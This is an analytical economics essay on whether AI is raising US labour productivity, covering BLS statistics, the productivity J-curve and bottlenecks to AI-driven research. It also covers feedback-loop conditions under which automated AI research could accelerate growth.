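The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes output per hour for businesses outside farming every quarter. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports preliminary BLS figures showing that it rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. That is the growth a whole year at the same pace would bring, so the rise within the quarter was about 0.9%. Output grew at an annualised rate of 3.7% and hours worked at only 0.1%.

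Longer periods are more informative. The revised figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), an article in the Polish financial newspaper *Parkiet*.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
| --- | --- |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

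Output per hour has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than it did in the previous business cycle. Over nearly seven years, that adds up to almost 5% more output per hour than the old rate would have produced. If AI were responsible, its effect would already be several times what Acemoglu expected over a decade.

The timing doesn't fit an AI explanation very well. The business cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* dates the run of solid productivity growth from late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared and long before most companies could have reorganised their work around it. Growth was faster in 2024 than in 2025 or the latest year, even though AI use was rising and the models were getting much better. A growing AI effect would tend to make growth speed up, unless something else was slowing it.

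Jones raises the possibility that electricity, computers and the other great inventions kept growth from falling below 2% rather than raising it above that rate. If so, AI could make a large contribution while the national growth rate stayed the same. The statistics can't rule this out, because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without AI.

Revisions are another problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, then revised it to 2.1% three months later. In an earlier revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters and left output unchanged. Together with growth in late 2025, this raised the average for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That change is about three times the yearly effect Acemoglu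 forecasts, so the effect would not be visible in these figures even if his forecast were exactly right.

Building datacentres can also raise output per hour, even if nobody uses AI productively. ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised* reported that output per hour grew at 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, and that economists said AI investment was lifting output while hiring slowed. A new datacentre counts as output when a firm builds it, even if its computers sit idle. Imported chips don't add to output, because GDP counts only what the country produces. Once the datacentre is running, it adds to the capital behind each hour of work.

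The effect of extra capital could be large. Capital has earned about 35% of US business income since 1950, by Jones and Tonetti's figures. If capital per hour had grown two percentage points a year faster than in the previous cycle, it would have added:

0.35 × 2 = 0.7 percentage points a year

That would account for all of the extra growth since 2019, with no improvement in TFP. The two-point figure is invented, but it shows why an analyst should wait for the TFP statistics, which come out later, before crediting AI with better methods of working.

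Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation could cause this by moving income from workers to the owners of machines. But the share also falls when profits grow faster than wages for any other reason, so the fall alone doesn't show whether AI is the cause.

Comparing industries avoids some of these difficulties, since a change in interest rates or government spending affects many industries at once. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that productivity had risen further above its pre-pandemic trend in industries where workers reported saving more time with AI. We would expect this pattern if AI were raising productivity.

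Faster productivity growth in industries that use a lot of AI could also have other causes. Software companies and banks use a lot of AI, but they also moved easily to remote work and had invested heavily in other technology. One check is whether productivity in these industries was already growing faster than elsewhere before late 2022. Another is to compare the productivity gain with the time AI saves. If AI saves workers in an industry 2% of their hours and the industry's productivity rises 6% above its trend, AI's direct savings explain at most a third of the rise.

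### Gains that arrive late

The computers Solow wrote about were slow to show up in the productivity figures. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* attributes such delays in general to firms first having to change how they work. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how those changes can make the statistics look worse before they look better.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units. It adopts AI and takes ten of them off their usual work for two years to clean up its records, rewrite its procedures and train their colleagues. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten workers are developing a valuable new way of working, which statisticians don't record as investment. When the ten return to their old jobs, the firm produces 115 units. Productivity now seems to have jumped, because statisticians didn't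 count the two years of work that made the rise possible. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

The effect is real but easy to misuse, because anyone disappointed by the figures can say every year that the gains are still to come.

The J-curve can hide only so much growth, because unrecorded investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. If firms spend a steady 5% of their effort on it, the measured level of productivity is too low but its growth rate is about right. To hide one percentage point of growth every year for five years, unrecorded investment would have to rise by about 5% of output over that period, which in the United States is roughly $1.5 trillion a year. Managers would notice that much staff time going into reorganisation, so surveys of how people spend their working hours should be able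 to detect it.

Comparing firms that started at different times provides a sharper test. If the J-curve explains weak results, firms that reorganised around AI in 2023 should reach the upswing before similar firms that began in 2025. If the early group still shows no advantage by 2028, after its spending on reorganisation has fallen, the explanation has failed for those firms. An analyst should set the date and the expected gain in advance, because otherwise anyone defending the explanation can keep postponing the upswing.

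US productivity has grown faster than in the previous cycle, so there is no dip in the national figures for the J-curve to explain. If firms are making large hidden investments, true productivity growth has been even higher than the measured 2.2% a year.

### Value outside GDP

Some gains may never show up in GDP. If someone uses a free chatbot to fill in a tax form instead of paying an accountant $200, GDP at first falls by $200, even though the form is just as complete. GDP recovers once the person spends the $200 on something else, but it still doesn't count the value of the chatbot's free help. It also leaves out time that people save at home.

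Economists can put a value on a free service by offering people money to give it up for a month. If 100 million Americans each wanted $20 a month to give up a free chatbot, GDP would leave out $24 billion of value a year. That is less than 0.1% of US GDP, so people would have to value these services far more highly to make a noticeable difference to the national total. Heavy users might value them that highly, since some would presumably want hundreds of dollars a month.

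Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that AI-based research could matter more for human well-being through its benefits for health or clean energy than through its effect on growth. Economists often value avoiding one death at about $10 million, the figure that Jones uses. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If new treatments cut that rate by a tenth, the benefit would be worth about $9,000 per person each year, or roughly a tenth of GDP per head. GDP would include only what people paid for the treatments and what they produced in their extra working years.

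The $9,000 is probably too high, because most of the people saved would be old and would gain fewer years than the standard value assumes. The benefit would also arrive late, because any drug an AI system proposed would still need years of clinical trials.

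## Deciding whether translation is the binding constraint

Clinical trials could limit what AI does for medicine. If AI systems proposed ten times as many drugs and hospitals still ran 100 trials a year, hardly any more medicines would reach patients, though a few more might if the proposals were better and fewer trials failed. If hospitals ran 200 trials, the number of new medicines might nearly double. Trials are the binding constraint in this example because running more of them increases output far more than improving the earlier steps does.

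The test needs both halves because either result alone could have another explanation. Output might barely respond to a better model because the model is only slightly better, or because firms have had it for only a month. Easing translation might raise output because the firm is short of everything, in which case easing almost any step would help.

How much a step limits progress also changes over time. In the earlier example of two processes that training needs, neither is the binding constraint at first. After AI has made one of them ten times as efficient, another 1% gain in that process adds only 0.09% to overall efficiency, while a 1% gain in the other adds 0.91%. Anyone who claims that translation is the binding constraint should therefore specify the period they mean.

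An insurer could run the test on translation by dividing its offices at random into four groups. The first keeps last year's model and the old procedures, and the second gets only the new model. The third keeps the old model but gets engineers who connect it to the firm's files and rewrite the procedures. The fourth gets both changes. With invented results, the change in claims settled per paid hour might be:

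| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old procedures | 0% | +1% |
| New procedures | +8% | +20% |

The better model adds only 1% with the old procedures but 11% (1.20/1.08) with the new ones. Translation is therefore the constraint under the old procedures, which keep the offices from using most of the research gain.

Merali's trial varied the model but not the procedures. Demirer and colleagues' data on programmers come closer to the full test, because they cover agents that probably help with review and testing as well as writing code. These agents raised releases by about twice the most that their fitted model predicts from unlimited code alone. This is roughly what we would expect if the agents eased a constraint, although the developers chose their own tools.

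### Two separate claims

Someone who calls translation the bottleneck may mean that it limits what AI does to the world, or that it limits how fast AI can improve itself.

The claim about the world has a good deal of support for now, since large gains in coding have led to much smaller gains in releases and hardly any that executives notice. But it covers only effects that pass through firms' output. A model that finds security holes in a power company's software can do harm without raising anyone's productivity.

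Weak translation need not limit self-improvement, because a laboratory can use its own model as soon as training finishes. In the 80,000 Hours scenario of research advancing rapidly inside a datacentre, weak translation limits AI's effects on the world for a while but doesn't limit self-improvement. Weak translation can limit self-improvement only if research needs something from the rest of the economy, such as money, chips, electricity or data.

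### The economic loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds that need into a model with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one field makes research in other fields more productive. In the economic loop, more capable AI raises output, which funds the compute and data that make AI more capable still. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

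In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations reach infinity at a finite date. If that 5% figure is roughly right, AI does not have to be good at most jobs for the economic loop to matter. But the simulation also assumes that AI does all software research, and Anthropic judged in August 2026 that none of its own research was at that level.

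Cunningham and colleagues give the condition for acceleration as a sum of three parts. As before, a is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on its own further improvement, b is the effect of capability on that improvement, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. Now let y be the pass-through from capability to output. Training compute and data raise capability with elasticities t and d. Compute for experiments and for running AI researchers raises the rate of algorithmic improvement with elasticities x and k. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates when:

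b × c / (1 − a) + y × (t + d) + y × c × (x + k) / (1 − a) > 1

The first term is the core loop, in which AI improves AI without outside help. If a is below 1, this term exceeds 1 exactly when the earlier total elasticity, E, does. The second term covers output spent on bigger training runs and more data, and the third covers output spent on more research. The formula assumes that 1% more output eventually buys 1% more of each kind of compute and data, and that neither a nor the second term exceeds 1 by itself.

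Both economic terms contain y. If capability had no effect on output, both would be zero and only the core loop would be left.

An illustration with invented values shows how much this can matter. Let a be 0.4 and let b, c and t all be 0.6, with d and x at 0.4 and k at 0.2. The core loop is then 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.6, which is too weak to sustain an acceleration. The second term is 1.0 × y and the third is 0.6 × y, so the condition becomes:

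0.6 + 1.6 × y > 1, or y > 0.25

A 1% rise in capability has to raise output by more than a quarter of 1%. Below that, progress keeps slowing unless someone adds outside resources. Here translation really does decide whether AI's self-improvement accelerates. With other values of b, and so of the core loop, the pass-through needed is quite different:

| Strength of the core loop | Pass-through to output needed |
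| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Above 1 | None |

So people who disagree about the core loop will also disagree about translation, even if they agree on all the facts about the economy. Someone who thinks the core loop is already above 1 has no reason to wait for productivity statistics before expecting research to accelerate.

The condition also leaves out how long each loop takes. A laboratory can copy a better algorithm to all its machines in an afternoon, but a new power station takes years to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower, and partly for that reason left those loops out of their calibration.

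### Revenue and investors' money

The output in this formula can also be a single laboratory's revenue, which can grow at other firms' expense while GDP stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures in which laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic among the exceptions.

A naive calculation puts that growth straight into the condition. If revenue triples in a year while the best models gain 15 points on the ECI, revenue rises by about 7% per point (ln(3)/15 = 0.073). Multiplying this by the earlier slope of 6.5 points per unit of log compute gives a loop of 0.48 through training compute. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported implies a core loop of about 0.56, so the two loops add up to 1.04, just above the threshold.

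This calculation attributes all new revenue to better models. When capability, revenue and research have all been growing steadily, attributing all the growth in revenue and research to capability gives a total near 1, however weak the real loops are. A useful estimate would have to separate the customers who came because the model improved from those who would have come anyway. A laboratory could partly do this by delaying an upgrade for a random group of customers and comparing their spending with that of other customers.

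Revenue can also understate the value of AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots were worth substantially more to their users than the companies earned from them. This extra value matters a lot for welfare, but the companies can't use it to buy chips.

Outside investment is a second substitute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it pays for most of what laboratories spend, so the relevant pass-through may be from capability to fundraising. Investors act on their expectations, which an impressive benchmark score can raise years before any firm produces more. Translation can therefore stay weak for some time without slowing research.

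Investors can't fund AI research indefinitely, because they have only so much money. If spending on AI were 1% of GDP and tripled every year, it would equal the whole of GDP in a little over four years. Cunningham and colleagues argue against an acceleration partly on the grounds that AI research may "run out of GDP". Investors would want returns well before then, and if they lost patience, translation could become the binding constraint quite suddenly, because a laboratory that had looked independent of the wider economy would have to rely on revenue from its customers.

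Money doesn't remove every obstacle either. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s finding that developers cancelled at least 20 American datacentre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion.

### Limits inside the laboratory

Self-improvement could stall for reasons other than weak translation. For example, laboratories could have plenty of money but too few chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't end up in a released model.

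Salaries are about a third of research costs, and the effect of a large increase in AI researchers depends on how well they can make up for a lack of chips. The formula that Jones and Tonetti apply to unlimited cognitive labour in the economy also works for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips:

| Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | Most that unlimited labour could multiply research effort |
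| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The ceiling rises about fifteenfold as the elasticity goes from 0.7 to 0.9. An ordinary statistical study could easily fail to tell those two values apart, so the data may not settle the question soon. Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate the elasticity was inconclusive. Epoch AI uses 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, as a rough guide. It expects a shortage of compute to end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency has risen tenfold. Factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, because a researcher without enough compute for an experiment can sometimes work out the answer without running it, while a factory worker would find it hard to make up for a missing machine tool.

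Some algorithms may also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report 2025 estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 8 times for small models and about 98 times at the frontier. A laboratory whose training runs stopped growing might therefore lose much of the benefit of new ideas. But researchers may have favoured such methods only because compute was growing so quickly. They also couldn't have tested methods that needed far more compute than they had, so the record contains only methods that suited the chips available at the time.

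Data could also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text used for pretraining. Developers seem able to make the gain from filtering only once. They can keep adding data for the later stages of training, and AI systems could help build the practice tasks used in those stages. Reed's objection, that most jobs leave no record for AI systems to practise on, applies much more to broad capability than to coding.

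Finally, a laboratory may not be able to use millions of AI researchers at once. The economist Philip Trammell argues in Epoch AI's article on parallelisation constraints that many would try the same idea or have to wait for one another's results. If the rate of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, 100 times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. More researchers may also not make up for a lack of talent. The usual models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls this implausible.

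Copies of an AI system might coordinate better than students, because they can share everything they learn. Later generations would also be more numerous and more able. But work still has to wait for training runs to finish, and in Burtsev's model the length of the development cycle limits progress when research is otherwise very fast.

### Whether software is enough

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better software could keep AI progress accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. If they are right, neither translation nor chip production can be the binding constraint on self-improvement.

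Eth and Davidson explain the condition for accelerating progress with the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. At four papers, the pace stays the same. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

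The central estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate is 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Each doubling takes about 82% as long as the one before it if r is 1.4, and about 19% longer if r is 0.8.

These estimates count researchers, who also had more and more compute over the same years. That could make research labour look more powerful than it is. If experimental compute grew as fast as the number of researchers, and labour accounts for a third of research effort, a loop on fixed chips could be much weaker than 1.4. How much weaker depends on whether better algorithms also make experiments cheaper:

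| When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run | Strength of the loop |
| --- | --- |
| The same number of useful experiments | 0.47 |
| About 1.4 times as many | 0.93 |
| Twice as many | 1.4 |

The table holds labour's share at a third throughout. This assumption favours the software loop, because the share would fall if compute were hard to replace.

Forethought's answer to the compute objection belongs in the bottom row. Past algorithmic progress has reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could support more of them. Sceptics reply that researchers learn little about very large models from small experiments, so the experiments have to grow with the models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether they have to. I would put more weight on this question than on any further estimate of r from image recognition.

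The case for acceleration is stronger if AI also helps to make chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds of about 50% that the software feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. The two chip loops require translation, because AI has to become useful to chip designers and factories, but only in one supply chain rather than across the economy. A measure of AI's effect on the average firm could therefore miss the translation that matters most for AI's self-improvement.

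### Whether research is where the value lies

In Epoch AI's article on broad automation, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the debate gives research too much attention. They estimate that private and public R&D together added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour grew by 1.9% a year, so R&D accounted for about a fifth of that growth. Capital accounted for around half. Management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge contributed to the rest.

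They also compare elasticities. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%. A 1% increase in R&D spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, even if R&D were responsible for all growth in total factor productivity, an assumption they consider much too generous. They conclude that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work across the economy.

The comparison is persuasive for equal percentage increases, but AI may not increase the two inputs equally. At these elasticities, doubling the labour available to the economy multiplies output by about 1.5, as does quadrupling research. If AI could multiply research a hundredfold, output would be about four times as high. Past shares of growth are a poor guide to that case, because research has never grown so quickly.

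Whether research could grow a hundredfold depends on the field, because of the bottlenecks in Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research. Erdil and Barnett list 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and only six need abstract reasoning alone. If each task took the same time and AI did those six instantly, medical research would go at most 1.75 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.3, that would raise output by about 18%, and only if every field of research sped up as much.

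The best reply to Jones is that a better mind may choose better experiments as well as finish its own tasks sooner. If a laboratory can test only 20 compounds a year, and choosing them better raises the number that work from one to two, its useful results double even though it tests no faster. No one knows how far intelligence can keep improving these choices, and the limit probably differs between fields such as chemistry and education.

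AI research could also be an exception to Erdil and Barnett's prediction that AI will take over many routine jobs first. Laboratories understand their own work, keep detailed records of it, pay very high salaries and don't need a regulator's permission to automate. Failures also matter less in research, where one good idea can make up for 99 bad ones, than in insurance, where a firm can't get 99 claims wrong for each one it settles correctly. In 2026 AI seems to be used more extensively in the laboratories than in most firms. That doesn't refute the prediction, which is about AI taking over research completely.

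### Whether adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and institutions change. They treat inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products as separate stages. On their view, the economy would change gradually even after a sudden advance in the laboratory, because organisations would need years to rearrange their work, as factories did with electricity.

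A new firm could avoid some of this delay. A new insurer, for example, can build its procedures around AI, undercut the older firms and take their customers. It would still need a licence, capital and people willing to trust it with their claims. AI laboratories adopt their own models immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere can hold back AI research only through money, chips or data.

Others expect capable AI to remove these obstacles itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a version of this view, in which automated AI engineers end up "solving all the remaining bottlenecks". The view has some merit, because much of the work of bringing AI into a firm, such as connecting the model to old software, tidying records and writing procedures, is done on a computer. An AI system that could do all of this would make its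 own adoption much cheaper.

According to the quoted passage, however, choices by society and regulation could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law. More intelligent AI doesn't automatically shorten such delays. If bringing AI into an insurer takes eight months of technical work and then four months of waiting for approval, an AI engineer that did the technical work instantly would cut the total from 12 months to four. That is three times as fast, but better engineering can't reduce the remaining four months. A very capable system might make a more convincing case to the regulator, but it can't produce a year's record of safe use in less than a year.

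The table shows what would favour each view and how things stand in 2026. Several of the views can be right at once, because they are about different steps.

| View | What would favour it | Evidence in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak translation limits AI's effects on the economy | Better models add little until firms change how they work | AI multiplied commits by 2.8 but releases by only 1.3; executives reported a gain of about 0.3% over three years |
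| Weak translation limits self-improvement | Laboratories cut research because customers don't pay enough | Little sign yet; revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and investors cover most spending |
| Software feedback is enough (Eth and Davidson) | Progress keeps speeding up at a laboratory that has stopped adding chips | Anthropic found no sustained doubling in pace from AI, and chip stocks are still growing |
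| Compute for experiments limits research | More researchers on the same chips add little | Whitfill and Wu's estimate is inconclusive; a pace that less than doubled despite a fourfold staff uplift fits, but staff may have overestimated |
| Algorithms pay off only at large scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | New methods help small training runs much less than large ones | Supported for pretraining by 2025 estimates; nobody has tested a long freeze in compute |
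| Data limit capability | Models improve only in fields where developers buy or build data | In small models, chat training improved conversation far more than extra checkable questions did |
| Research can't run in parallel (Trammell) | Ten times as many agents produce much less than ten times the progress | Agents' gains on the NanoGPT speedrun flattened out after a few thousand dollars |
| Most value comes from broad automation (Erdil and Barnett) | Routine jobs go to AI before research does, and produce most of its value | Mixed; Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its AI research work, while average use in other firms is light |
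| Bottlenecks differ by research field (Benjamin Jones) | AI speeds up computer-based research much more than laboratory science | Weak support; in one trial, mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help with laboratory tasks |
| Adoption sets the pace (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Firms with the same model get very different results, depending on when they reorganised | The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months; data on reorganisation are scarce |
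| Capable AI solves translation itself | Each new model needs fewer hours of human work to set up in a firm | Indirect; agents that work alongside programmers raised releases by 20%, against 10% for autocomplete |
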